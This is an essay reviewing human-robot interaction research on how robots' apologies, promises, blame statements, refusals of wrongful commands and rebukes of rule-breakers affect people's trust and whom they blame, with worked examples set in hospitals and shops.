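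The separate questionnaire items are more informative than the total. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth, which included how friendly and supportive it seemed, returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence, such as whether it was reliable and met the needs of the task, only rose from the low 50s to the low 60s. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Engelhardt and Hansson, where an apology made the robot likeable again but did much less to improve how intelligent people thought it was.

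It is reasonable that warmth recovered more than competence, since the robot had just been friendly but had not fetched the right brick. It is stranger that competence recovered at all. The researchers had planned both the failure and the apology, so the robot had not shown that it could detect its own errors, which would have been one reason to think it more competent.

Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, however, trust fell further after the first apology. Several of the sceptics said that on a noisy building site with little time, they would prefer immediate action to an apology. Some of the enthusiasts found human speech odd from a machine with a dog's face. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but the sceptics' complaint is fair, because a worker waiting for a brick still needs it after the robot apologises.

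### Repeated errors and broken promises

After the first failure, 90 per cent of the students said they would give the robot another chance. After the second, only 63 per cent did. Some of those who refused doubted that a robot that had failed at both of its easy jobs was ready for a building site. This is good reasoning, because one error might be bad luck, but each further error makes it more likely that something is wrong with the robot, and repeating the same apology doesn't change that.

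A University of Michigan experiment compared how well apologies, denials, explanations and promises repaired people's trust in a robot that made several mistakes. None of them fully repaired trust after three mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023). Webb and colleagues point out that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

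However, trust does not always keep falling. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as though it were holding something. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. It changed little after that, and the number of failures so far did not significantly predict trust.

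The robot made no errors in the other three puzzles, which may explain why trust levelled off. Participants had also heard beforehand that the robot might make minor errors. If a robot fails at a steady rate, people learn less and less about it over time, so their trust should eventually settle near its true reliability. The levelling-off would then be a sign of calibration, although the experiment included no question about how often participants expected the robot to fail.

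For some participants the robot repeated the same kind of failure, and for others it failed in a different way each time. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. After the second failure, people whose robot had failed in two different ways rated it as less intelligent, but this difference was gone by the third failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a repeated fault seems to belong to one part of the machine, while different faults make the whole system look unsound.

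The robot responded to each failure in one of three ways. It ignored the failure, apologised because something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any repairs, or named the error, apologised and put it right if it could. For the misplaced piece and the failed grip, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged the failure than when it ignored it. One participant whose robot had said nothing felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". The vague acknowledgement did about as well as the precise one, even though it left the repair to the person.

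This suggests that much of the benefit came from telling people what was happening. It can't be attributed to the apology alone, because the robot never apologised without also giving some information or asking for help. When the robot had only frozen, acknowledging it made no significant difference. Many participants had taken the pause for ordinary processing time, and apologising for a fault nobody has noticed may only draw attention to it.

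Promises are riskier than other responses to an error. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments that tested promises, though they did not test any themselves. In one, by Karli and colleagues, a robot that promised to do better gained more trust than one that only explained its failure. The other, *Robot Broken Promise?* by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, is an online study of repeated failures in which the robot's words did not match its behaviour. When a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell more than when it had not responded to the first failure at all.

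An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user knows that a robot is right 70 per cent of the time. After an error, the robot promises that it has fixed the problem. If the promise is true, the robot will now be right 95 per cent of the time. The user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that, and so expects the robot to be right about 82 per cent of the time. Then it fails again. A failure is six times as likely if the promise was false (30 per cent against 5 per cent), so the user now thinks there is only about a 14 per cent chance that it was true, and expects the robot to be right about 74 per cent of the time.

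A user who had heard no promise would have expected 70 per cent all along and lost no trust at the second failure. So a broken promise can cause a bigger fall just because it raised expectations first. In this example, though, the user still ends up slightly above 70 per cent. For a broken promise to leave a robot worse off than if it had said nothing, it must also damage something else, most likely the user's belief in what the robot says. That damage would be serious for a robot that gives warnings or directions.

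People may also judge a broken promise differently depending on why they think it happened. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, studied a robot that broke a promise during a competitive game. Webb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that an apology can help when people attribute the error to a lack of competence. A robot that says it will bring the right brick and brings the wrong one has probably made a mistake. If it says this every time and nobody has changed its software, a user could fairly conclude that the company knew the promise was empty.

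### What a scripted robot can truthfully apologise for

Harland and colleagues reviewed research on human apologies and found twelve parts that an apology may contain. They illustrate the parts with a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone. The table applies the same parts to a robot that has taken a patient's tablets to the wrong room, using invented lines for the robot. The last column lists what would have to be true for the robot's words to be more than a performance.

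| Part of an apology | What the robot could say or do | What would make it genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | "Sorry" | Little, since it is a convention that marks an apology |
| Responsibility | "I caused the mix-up" | Records showing that the robot caused it |
| Affirmation | "Room 12 is still waiting for its tablets" | A check of what arrived where |
| Explanation | "My camera misread the room number" | A diagnosis of this particular error |
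| Moral admission | "It was careless of me" | An understanding of its duties, which a script doesn't supply |
| Regret | "I feel terrible about this" | A feeling, which a script doesn't supply |
| Reform | "I now scan each room number twice" | A change that is already in place |
| Repair | "I'm taking the tablets to room 12 now" | The robot doing so |
| Petition | "Please give me another chance" | A user who is free to say no |
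| Dialogue | Listening to the nurse's complaint | A way for the complaint to change something |
| Engagement | A concerned voice or face | Concern, which a script can only imitate |
| Demonstration | Bringing the tablets to the right room next time | Better performance |

Few apologies contain all twelve, and Harland and colleagues note that the waiter could just say sorry, admit that he was careless and offer to replace the book. A robot's apology can also be short. "Sorry, I went to the wrong room. I'm taking the tablets to room 12 now" contains a cue, an admission and a repair, and a nurse can check it by going to room 12. In the brick experiment, the robot made a sad face and asked for a second chance, which gave the students almost nothing to check.

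The most useful parts of an apology are the stated cause, the repair and the changed behaviour, because they tell people what to expect. If the cause was a dirty lens and someone has cleaned it, the nurse has a reason to trust the robot again. If the robot cannot identify the cause, it can still say so and tell the nurse which patient is waiting. Expressions of regret don't help her in this way, although a brief "sorry" may make the message less irritating, and most people would find it odd if a robot reported its error without one.

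Harland and colleagues list four abilities a robot needs to make these statements truthfully. It has to detect that something has gone wrong, unless a person tells it, then work out what its own behaviour contributed, explain the cause and change what it does next. A simple delivery robot may manage only some of this, but the company's engineers can find the cause, install the change and write the line afterwards. The robot can then truthfully announce a change that it didn't devise. The company shouldn't write "this won't happen again" before the robot has made the mistake, because nobody can know then whether it will be true.

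The wording should also depend on the size of the error. A long apology for a 15-second pause would take longer than the pause, and a cheerful "oops" after a medication error would be offensive. Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test whether humorous apologies work better after small errors than large ones. When the consequences are serious, the robot should tell the nurse which patient is affected and what to do about it before it apologises.

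Naderi and colleagues suggest that after two failures a robot should switch from apologising to showing its work and asking a person to confirm it. A robot that counts bricks, for example, could display a photograph of the pile and say, "I've been wrong twice today, so please check this number." This is as courteous as an apology, and it gives the worker a reason to trust the robot less until its counting improves.

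## A robot says whose fault it was

A robot that apologises for taking tablets to the wrong room implies that it made the mistake. When a robot works with someone, the other person may have made the mistake, and the designer has to decide whether the robot should say so. In *I think you are doing a bad job!* (2021), van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf compared two lines that differ only in whom they blame.

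### The same accusation with a different target

Sixty students each played a game with Pepper, the humanoid from the station videos, while a hidden experimenter controlled what it said. The student and the robot took turns counting objects in ten pictures. The students believed they were competing against other human–robot teams for a chance to win a gift card. Every student then saw on the screen that their team had come sixth and which partner had the lower score. Pepper said "Oh no, we came in sixth", followed by either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job".

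This made four groups of fifteen, in which the robot blamed either itself or the student, and did so either correctly or incorrectly. Blame counted as correct if it matched what the screen showed. Pepper played equally well in every group and the researchers had fixed the scores in advance, so a student who had counted perfectly might still read that they had let the team down.

In a second round, the student and Pepper judged whether pictures contained more black or more white. Pepper contradicted the student on four of the five pictures, and the researchers counted how often the student switched to Pepper's answer. The table compares the robot that blamed itself with the one that blamed the student.

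| Measure | Robot that blamed itself | Variation explained by whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Rated higher | 26% |
| Social trust (is it honest and well-meaning?) | Rated higher | 14% |
| Willingness to work with it again | Rated higher | 11% |
| Switching to its answers | Somewhat more often, not significant | 6% |
| Performance trust (is it reliable?) | No significant difference | 4% |

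The accusation clearly affected how much people liked the robot, but its effect on how much they relied on the robot is uncertain. With thirty people in each group, a true difference in performance trust as large as the one observed would reach significance only about a third of the time. Switching answers is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some students thought Pepper had sensors that could count the objects, and others said they tried to balance its answers with their own.

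Whether the robot's accusation matched what the screen showed had no significant effect on students' trust in it, how friendly they found it, or their willingness to work with it again. Students tended to find the robot friendliest when it took the blame for their mistakes, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

The experiment had no group in which Pepper announced the ranking without blaming anyone, so it can't show whether self-blame helped or accusation hurt. The students' reactions suggest that accusation hurt. Almost all the students Pepper blamed were indignant, while most of those who heard it blame itself ignored the remark and a few said "awww".

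An earlier experiment, *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), did include a third option. People taught a robot their personal preferences, and the robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, itself or the team. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and they preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two. A robot that says "We got this wrong" is still partly blaming the listener, even if the wording may seem tactful.

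People may also respond to a robot's accusation by blaming the robot. In *When the robot criticizes you*, a robot taught 63 people a physical movement and then evaluated their attempts. Those who got a bad evaluation tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who got a good one took the credit themselves. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. It is a problem for robot trainers because their criticism is useful only if people act on it.

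### Does the wording change whom people blame?

Someone can dislike a robot's accusation and still accept that it is true, so researchers have to ask people who was at fault to find out whether a robot's words shift blame. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp put this question to 36 people who played a Tetris-like puzzle on a screen with an animated character called Sam. Each team tried to get into a top-ten list, which the researchers had set up so that every team failed.

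For half the participants, Sam looked angry and said "Now it is your fault that we lost!" For the other half, Sam looked regretful, admitted being "somehow responsible", apologised, and promised it would not happen again. People rated the apologetic Sam as more trustworthy (3.8 against 2.6 out of 5) and were keener to play with it again (4.0 against 2.3). They rated the two versions about equally competent.

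The participants then said whether they blamed Sam, themselves or both equally. Just over half chose both, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of the 17 or so people who blamed only Sam or only themselves, 71 per cent agreed with Sam's verdict, whichever it was. About half would be expected to agree if Sam's words had no influence, but with so few people, a split this uneven would often arise by chance. Sam's verdict may have swayed some of them, but the experiment was too small to show it.

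*AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?* (Liao, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, found a larger shift. Participants imagined a team of humans and an AI system that made a wrong decision and then apologised. The AI had either a lot of power in the team or only a little, and it either took the blame or pointed to an outside cause. In all four versions, people assigned more responsibility to the AI after the apology than before it, and less to its human teammates. But every version included an apology, so the change may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

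The effect of the excuse depended on the AI's power. People held a powerful AI more responsible when it took the blame than when it blamed someone or something else, so they seem to have believed what it said. But they held a weak AI more responsible when it made an excuse. Perhaps an excuse from a junior team member sounds like an attempt to escape a small share of the blame, and people respond by assigning it more.

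No experiment discussed so far varies politeness alone and then measures whom people blame, so the claim that courteous wording shifts blame rests on indirect evidence. Sam's two versions differed in whom they blamed, in their facial expressions and in whether they apologised, while the AI in the thesis always apologised.

A suitable experiment would be easy to design. After a mix-up in a hospital, a robot could say one of four things:

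- "The tablets went to room 14 instead of room 12."
- "I'm sorry, the tablets went to room 14 instead of room 12."
- "I took the tablets to room 14 instead of room 12."
- "I'm sorry, I took the tablets to room 14 instead of room 12."

Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the robot, the nurse who loaded it, the person supervising it remotely, the hospital and the manufacturer. Comparing the first two lines would show how "I'm sorry" affects blame when the robot admits nothing, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of an admission without an apology.

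### Taking the blame or pointing to an outside cause

In the thesis, an AI that took the blame kept more of people's trust than one that blamed an outside cause, although neither apology restored trust to its level before the error. *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (Bai and Chen, 2024) found the opposite. As Webb and colleagues summarise the experiment, a robot departed from the route a person had told it to take, then blamed an outside cause, its own lack of ability or its own lack of integrity, or explained nothing. Blaming an outside cause repaired trust best, and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst.

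The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the errors were different. A wrong decision makes people doubt the machine's competence, while leaving an assigned route makes them doubt whether the robot follows instructions at all. That doubt disappears if the robot turned because a corridor was blocked, but the robot confirms it by admitting that it disregarded the instruction.

Research on trust between people supports this explanation. Buchholz and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kim and others in which taking full responsibility worked better after a failure of competence, while partly blaming something external worked better after a failure of integrity. People can forgive someone who admits to a lapse in skill, since skill varies from day to day and improves with practice. Admitting dishonesty does more damage because it seems to reveal the person's character.

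Two more robot experiments fit the pattern. In *Explanations and trust*, 148 people watched videos of a robot that left its planned search path. Trust fell, and people shifted responsibility from the robot's human partner to the robot. Explanations limited the loss of trust best when they gave a reason for the change and showed that the robot was aware of its surroundings. In the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues, the robot would not come when called because it was helping someone else evacuate. Players who heard this reason rated the robot's integrity higher after the game than before, while those who heard only "I'm busy" rated it lower.

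But the type of error can't be the whole explanation. Zhang (2021) combined three types of robot failure with four responses: an apology in which the robot accepted blame, an apology in which it blamed something else, a denial, and no response. Across 743 observations, the theory about competence and integrity explained only part of the differences in trust. People also didn't separate a robot's competence from its integrity quite as they do with other people. This is reasonable, because a robot that seems to ignore an instruction may have failed to recognize it.

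How the robot shifts blame also matters. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after failures of both competence and integrity. In the online hospital game, denial preserved more trust than any other message, but that game didn't measure discomfort. "I didn't make a mistake" rejects a complaint, whereas "The corridor was blocked, so I turned left" answers a question and gives the listener something to check.

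The two strategies are hard to separate in practice. Buchholz and colleagues call their apologetic Sam self-blaming, but its apology continued "I was not able to concentrate today because I have caught a virus". Sam thus accepts some of the blame and puts the rest on a virus, so the apology's success could count as evidence for either strategy.

It is still unclear how much the severity of an error matters, since the worst outcome for the players in these games was a low ranking. Van der Hoorn and colleagues suspect that people may even find it funny when a robot blames the wrong player, but a nurse whom a robot wrongly accused of a medication error could lose her job. The game therefore doesn't show that false accusations are generally no worse than true ones.

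The same applies to false confessions. They did no harm in the game because, as van der Hoorn and colleagues acknowledge, the blame didn't affect how well anyone played afterwards. But suppose a hospital robot fails to make twenty deliveries in a month, ten because staff left trolleys across a doorway and ten because its map is wrong. Staff won't learn to move the trolleys if the robot always says "My mistake", and nobody will correct the map if it always says the door was blocked. Even if staff like the robot, patients wait longer for their tablets in both cases.

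A robot sometimes has to tell a person that the error was theirs. Buchholz and colleagues recommend this only when the person is obviously or probably more to blame. Their participants also wanted Sam to offer praise and suggestions, or to discuss a strategy. A robot that says "The trolley is blocking the door. Could you move it so that I can get through?" identifies the cause and the remedy without blaming whoever left the trolley there.

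### Telling people that the words are scripted

A company could try to avoid the problem by telling people that the robot follows a script. If listeners know that the robot had no choice, they might not hold its rudeness against it or give it credit for its courtesy. *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction*, an experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen, tested this with 394 people online.

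Participants watched a short film about soil and then took a quiz from the robot Pepper, which they believed was connected to them live. They had fifteen seconds to answer each of ten questions, which were deliberately hard to answer, such as "How big are sand grains?" After every second answer, Pepper praised or insulted them, regardless of what they had written. The insults included "I am impressed by how bad you are at this". Beforehand, half the participants read that the robot decided freely what to say. The others read that a programmer had specified every comment and that the robot had no choice.

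The disclosure affected how responsible people held Pepper for its words. Those who thought it was choosing them held it more responsible and thought it had more control over its actions, but even they did not hold it very responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, where a low score means that the programmers were responsible rather than the robot, the overall average was 1.7. The published statistics imply averages of about 1.5 for the scripted robot and 2.0 for the one believed to choose its own words.

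People found the insulting Pepper much less sociable than the flattering one, and the gap was about the same whether or not they thought a programmer had written the lines. The researchers interpret this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook their circumstances. In the classic demonstration, people who read an essay thought it expressed the writer's real opinion even though a coin toss had decided which side the writer had to argue.

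That interpretation is doubtful. The sociability scale used pairs of words such as "cold" and "warm", and a person can call a recorded insult cold without believing that the machine chose it. When the researchers asked directly about responsibility, participants took the programmer into account. They seem to have found Pepper unpleasant to deal with while holding someone else mostly responsible.

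People who thought Pepper had chosen its own compliments enjoyed the interaction less, once the researchers adjusted for the greater control people saw in a robot that could choose its words. Many said the praise did not match how they thought they had done. Empty praise from a robot that has supposedly assessed someone's answers shows bad judgement, not just a bad script. Companies that describe a robot's stock courtesies as its own opinion therefore risk making the interaction less enjoyable.

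Other evidence shows that people still give a robot some of the blame for behavior that someone programmed. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a robot called Robovie to lie to students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. More often than not, the students held Robovie morally accountable, though less than they would a person and more than they would a vending machine.

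Apparent autonomy seems to affect blame for a robot's actions as well as its words. Wells reports in *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox* that employees in three fields said they would blame a robot colleague for an accident at work if the robot was autonomous. A company that advertises its robot as making its own decisions may therefore lead the public to blame the robot more and the company less.

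### How the robot's apparent identity may affect blame

Many companies have the script spoken in a voice that sounds like a woman's. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that this choice can distort how people respond to errors. They start from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of blame, in which people hold each other responsible through reactions such as resentment. They object that his account tends to treat everyone as equals. In practice, people may resent someone for stepping outside a subordinate role, even when that person has done nothing morally wrong.

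Stedtler and Leventi apply this to robots using Mahmood and Huang's experiment on voice assistants that made mistakes. Male participants preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and they interrupted the assistants more often than women did. Stedtler and Leventi also cite an experiment in which teenagers liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a male robot more when it did the same. They fear a cycle in which a female-sounding machine that keeps apologising confirms the expectation that women should smooth things over, and people then blame women who don't.

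The first half of this argument has some support, since people can evidently respond differently to the same words in a different voice. However, both experiments measured liking rather than blame. Stedtler and Leventi also cite evidence that how people treat robots can carry over to how they treat each other, but they present the possibility that apologetic robots lead people to blame women as a risk that needs research.

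A company that tests several robot apologies in a female voice and keeps the most popular may be selecting for a stereotype without knowing it. Repeating the test with a male voice and one that is hard to identify as male or female would show whether people like the apology itself or like hearing it from a woman. Stedtler and Leventi would go further and sometimes let a robot's glitches disrupt people's habits instead of making every interaction smooth. That might suit an art installation, but a nurse waiting for tablets needs the robot to work.

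### The people behind "my mistake"

When a hospital robot says "My mistake" after a failed delivery, it doesn't mention anyone who could have prevented the failure. A remote supervisor may have approved the route while watching nine other robots. The hospital, which operates the robot, may have told staff to stop checking deliveries. The manufacturer may have known for weeks that the map was out of date. The manufacturer also wrote the apology, which blames the robot even though the robot made none of these decisions.

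The blame experiments also leave out the people who decide what the robot says and does. When Pepper told students which of them had done a bad job, a member of the research team was speaking through it from behind a room divider, and the team had decided the ranking. Buchholz and colleagues had programmed Sam always to take the same awkward block, which made lines harder to complete. Yet their questionnaire let participants assign responsibility only to Sam, themselves or both, so they could not blame the programmers.

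The quiz experiment did let people assign responsibility to the programmers, and people gave them most of it. This is encouraging, because it suggests that people still consider the humans behind a robot when reminded of them. But the question mentioned the programmers, and half the participants had just read that a programmer had written the insults. Neither reminder is present when a nurse hears a robot say "My mistake" in a corridor.

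The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described another way companies can escape blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology and its maker. In the hospital, the human could be the remote supervisor, who was formally in charge of ten robots but could watch only one at a time, or the nurse who happened to load the tray.

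The AI's power may explain why this seems to contradict the thesis from Taiwan, in which an apology moved responsibility away from the human teammates. People held the powerful AI more responsible for the error than the weak one, and they put more of the blame on humans who worked with the weak AI. A supervisor who is officially in control of a robot is in the same position as those humans, so an apology from the robot might relieve the supervisor of some blame that they don't deserve.

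This would be fairer to the supervisor, but it would not make anyone fix the map. A robot cannot compensate a patient, hire a second supervisor or decide to release an update. If people are satisfied when the robot accepts the blame, the manufacturer gets fewer complaints and has less reason to change anything. None of these experiments measured how much people blamed the company before and after a robot's apology, so we don't know whether they are satisfied.

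A company can script a polite robot without using it to avoid responsibility. The robot can name the organisation that has to deal with the error, which is usually clear from the start. The pedestrian in Philadelphia who spent half a day trying to find out who recorded complaints about delivery robots needed that name more than an apology. The robot should not say that the supervisor made a mistake, because that would accuse the nearest human before anyone had investigated. In the hospital, it could say, "I'm sorry, this delivery went to the wrong room. The hospital's robot team is responsible for putting it right, and you can reach them on extension 40."

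## A robot refuses an order or rebukes a rule-breaker

A robot sometimes has to refuse to help a person do something wrong, or ask them to stop. Suppose a hospital worker tells a delivery robot to bring a patient's painkillers to the staff room. If the robot answers "I'm afraid that could be a little difficult", the worker may not realise that it has refused, let alone that the request was wrong. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots must be able to reject commands that could harm people, and that how they phrase the refusal matters too.

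Researchers usually start from the principle of proportionality: the force of a rebuke should match the seriousness of the wrong. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a rebuke threatens the regard a person wants from others, and a more serious wrong justifies a greater threat. Wen and Williams (2022) warn in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* that a mismatch can make communication less effective and damage rapport between people and robots. A mild remark about a theft might also suggest that theft is acceptable.

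### A hint and a wallet

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) tested replies that were too harsh and too soft. Fifty-eight people watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

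People found the rebuke much too harsh in the hint case, and this was the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. Weaker evidence suggested that the question was too soft in the wallet case. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the softer reply when unsure.

That advice is based only on how much people like the robot, but the main worry about a soft reply is that it condones the wrong. In the experiment, the robot's reply made no meaningful difference to how permissible people thought it would be for Pepper to obey. Earlier work by two of the researchers had found that a robot can weaken a norm just by asking a harmless-sounding question about an order. They suspect that the replies in the Battleship videos didn't weaken the norm because neither implied that Pepper was willing to obey. If so, a robot can refuse gently without weakening the norm, as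 long as people can tell that it is refusing.

### Polite but clear

*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) compared four ways a robot can refuse a request. The 31 participants, recruited at an engineering university, each played Riley, who is building a circuit with a robot and a colleague called Sam. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley asks the robot to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, to take five minutes off the team's time, to agree that Sam is unqualified, or to prank Sam by pretending not to recognise him. Each participant heard the robot refuse each request in all four ways.

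In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people. Each person watched videos of four of the sixteen combinations. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Strategy | The robot's reply | Effective (lab) | Effective (online) | Appropriate (lab) | Appropriate (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
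| Bald | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Negative politeness | An apology and a formal reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Positive politeness | "Hey friend", followed by "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Off record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

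In both experiments, people judged the direct replies in the first two rows more effective than the indirect ones, and the formal reply the most appropriate. They also rated the formal reply the most polite of the four but about as effective as the flat refusal, so politeness did not make a refusal seem weaker. Vague replies did seem weaker, and one online participant complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no".

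However, each strategy had only one reply, and the friendly one was also passive-aggressive. A friendly reply that was also clear, such as "Sorry, friend, I won't do that to Sam", might have done better. The effectiveness ratings were also predictions, since nobody measured whether a reply stopped anyone from cheating.

The laboratory follow-up confirmed that people prefer direct wording, but it only partly supported proportionality. After the first experiment, Mott and colleagues had recommended bounded proportionality, in which a robot uses only direct language but varies its harshness. For example, it would give the flat refusal when someone could lose money and the formal reply to an insult or a prank. In the follow-up, people found the formal reply to the insult more appropriate than the flat refusal and just as effective, but for the pay code they found the two equally appropriate.

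The online results did not clearly show that the best reply depended on the request. The follow-up presents this as stronger support for bounded proportionality, because people preferred direct replies whatever Riley had asked. But a robot that always gave the formal reply would have scored as well as one that switched between the two replies.

People also said the formal reply was softer than the requests deserved, even though they found it the most appropriate. Perhaps they don't think a robot has the standing to be as harsh as a person, or perhaps none of the requests was bad enough to need a harsh answer. Mott and colleagues point out that their experiment included nothing as serious as hate speech or a slap.

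A refusal can also be clear but give the wrong reason. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 97 people watched videos of someone telling the small robot NAO to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Participants chose between four refusals, and in 258 of 291 choices they picked one that said the act would be wrong. About half of those also mentioned the robot's chance of failing. Participants picked the refusal that gave only the chance of failure 13 times, and a bare "I cannot do that" 20 times.

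People often decline requests politely by claiming they can't help. But if a robot is ordered to hit a sleeping woman and says only that it would probably miss, it implies that a robot with better aim could go ahead.

### Asking real rule-breakers to stop

Edirisinghe's doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (2024), tested robots on people who were actually breaking rules. In the first trial, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, a child-sized humanoid called Robovie worked for 13 days in a shop that sold a soccer team's clothing and souvenirs. It greeted customers, showed them where to find products, and asked anyone without a face mask to put one on.

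The design followed three principles, based partly on interviews with shop staff: the robot should seem friendly, ask politely, and never admonish anyone by mistake. People who tried a prototype found even "Please put on a mask" too harsh, so the robot said "Would you please put on a mask?" and thanked those who did. To prevent mistakes, a human operator checked the robot's judgement before it spoke.

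Robovie admonished four people in 13 days, and three complied. A father pulled his mask up from his chin, a boy put his mask on, and another boy's mother put one on him. A small girl walked away without answering. Four cases are too few to show that the polite wording worked.

Of 30 customers interviewed, 27 accepted the idea of a robot that admonishes people, but the robot had not admonished any of them. Fourteen thought a reprimand would be easier to take from a robot than from a person. One said that with a robot "it doesn't feel like people are spying on you", although a person was checking what the robot had detected.

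The second trial gives much better evidence about behaviour. For ten days, Robovie wore a security guard's uniform and managed the queue for a train ride at a children's event. Professional guards had told Edirisinghe that they make requests politely but firmly, because people might ignore a request that is too soft. When visitors left a gap in the queue, the robot said, "Could you please move forward?" It repeated a request up to three times.

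Visitors corrected their behaviour in 52 of the 54 valid cases, though some did so only after the second or third request. In the other two, staff had to step in. In one, a mother ignored the robot three times and kept talking to her children, then joined the queue as a member of staff walked over.

Compliance was high, but closing a gap in a queue takes almost no effort. Four of the six admonished visitors who gave interviews said they had complied because they realised their mistake. A polite reminder is enough for people who haven't noticed that the queue has moved, but someone who is deliberately pushing in may react differently. The trial also didn't compare the polite request with a blunter one, so we can't tell how much the courtesy contributed.

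### When people ignore the first request

Researchers have used videos of ERICA, an android that looks like a woman, to study what a robot should do after a polite request fails. Ninety-eight people in the United States watched ERICA deal with someone who was ignoring a diet, smoking where it was prohibited, or breaking COVID-19 rules. ERICA first made a polite appeal, then tried again by staying polite, giving reasons, or showing displeasure or anger.

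Participants preferred the robot to show anger at someone breaking COVID-19 rules and displeasure at the smoker. They had no clear preference when someone ignored a diet, perhaps because that mainly harms the person doing it. People who cared more about following rules thought better of the robot when it showed displeasure or anger, while more agreeable people liked it less.

A robot's appearance also matters. In another experiment with 100 people, participants said they would be more inclined to obey ERICA when it was authoritative, but more inclined to obey CommU, a small childlike robot, when it was displeased.

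These results suggest that people may accept a robot becoming firmer after someone ignores its polite request, particularly if other people are at risk. But the participants judged how a robot should treat someone else, and people may approve of anger towards a smoker more readily than anger towards themselves. The experiment also had no condition in which ERICA was angry from the start, so it can't show that the repeated violation made anger acceptable.

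In the queue trial, Robovie got some people to move by repeating the same courteous request. When that failed, a member of staff succeeded without the robot becoming harsher. Calling a person may often be a better way to escalate than anger, if someone is nearby.

Escalation also requires the robot to keep a record of what people have done. One participant in the online follow-up by Mott and colleagues thought a harsher response would be justified if Riley had made inappropriate requests before. About 20 of the 200 participants raised concerns about the robot's data, including whether it would report people to a supervisor. Others asked what authority it had over the team. If the robot says "I am sorry, we don't ask such things" but then informs the manager, it may do Riley more harm than if it had shouted and told nobody.

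### Urgent warnings and false accusations

Adding politeness to a robot's warnings can make the robot less safe, because the listener may not realize that the danger is urgent. Suppose a hospital visitor lights a cigarette beside a patient on oxygen. If the robot says "Excuse me, would you mind not smoking here?", the visitor may take it as a point of etiquette and have a last puff before complying. "Put that out now! The oxygen could feed a fire" makes the danger clear. The health-advice experiment with NAO pointed to the same problem.

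One objection to harsh robots is that they provoke reactance, as the cleaning robot's commands and threats did. A visitor who is arguing with a robot about smoking has not stopped smoking. Robots also misjudge who has broken a rule. In the queue, the robot asked its operator to confirm 101 apparent violations, and the operator rejected 39 as false. Even after this check, the robot admonished at least one group that had done nothing wrong.

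In the shop, the robot's errors outnumbered the real offences. Of the 179 customers whose faces it checked, 175 were wearing masks. It judged 152 of the 179 correctly, so at least 23 of its 27 errors concerned people who were following the rule. If it had treated all 23 as offenders and spoken without asking the operator, it would have wrongly admonished almost six customers for each one without a mask. A masked customer can laugh off a polite question asked by mistake, but would find an angry accusation in front of other shoppers much harder to forgive.

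This is a strong argument against harsh accusations but a much weaker one against urgent warnings. If the robot mistakes a pen for a cigarette and tells the visitor to put it out, the visitor is briefly startled and the patient is safe. The robot can also give the warning without judging the visitor, who may not have known about the oxygen. A robot can therefore reasonably warn people about a serious danger before it is certain, but it should be much surer before it accuses anyone. A shop robot that suspects a customer of stealing should alert staff and let them find out what happened, because a brief delay puts nobody in danger.

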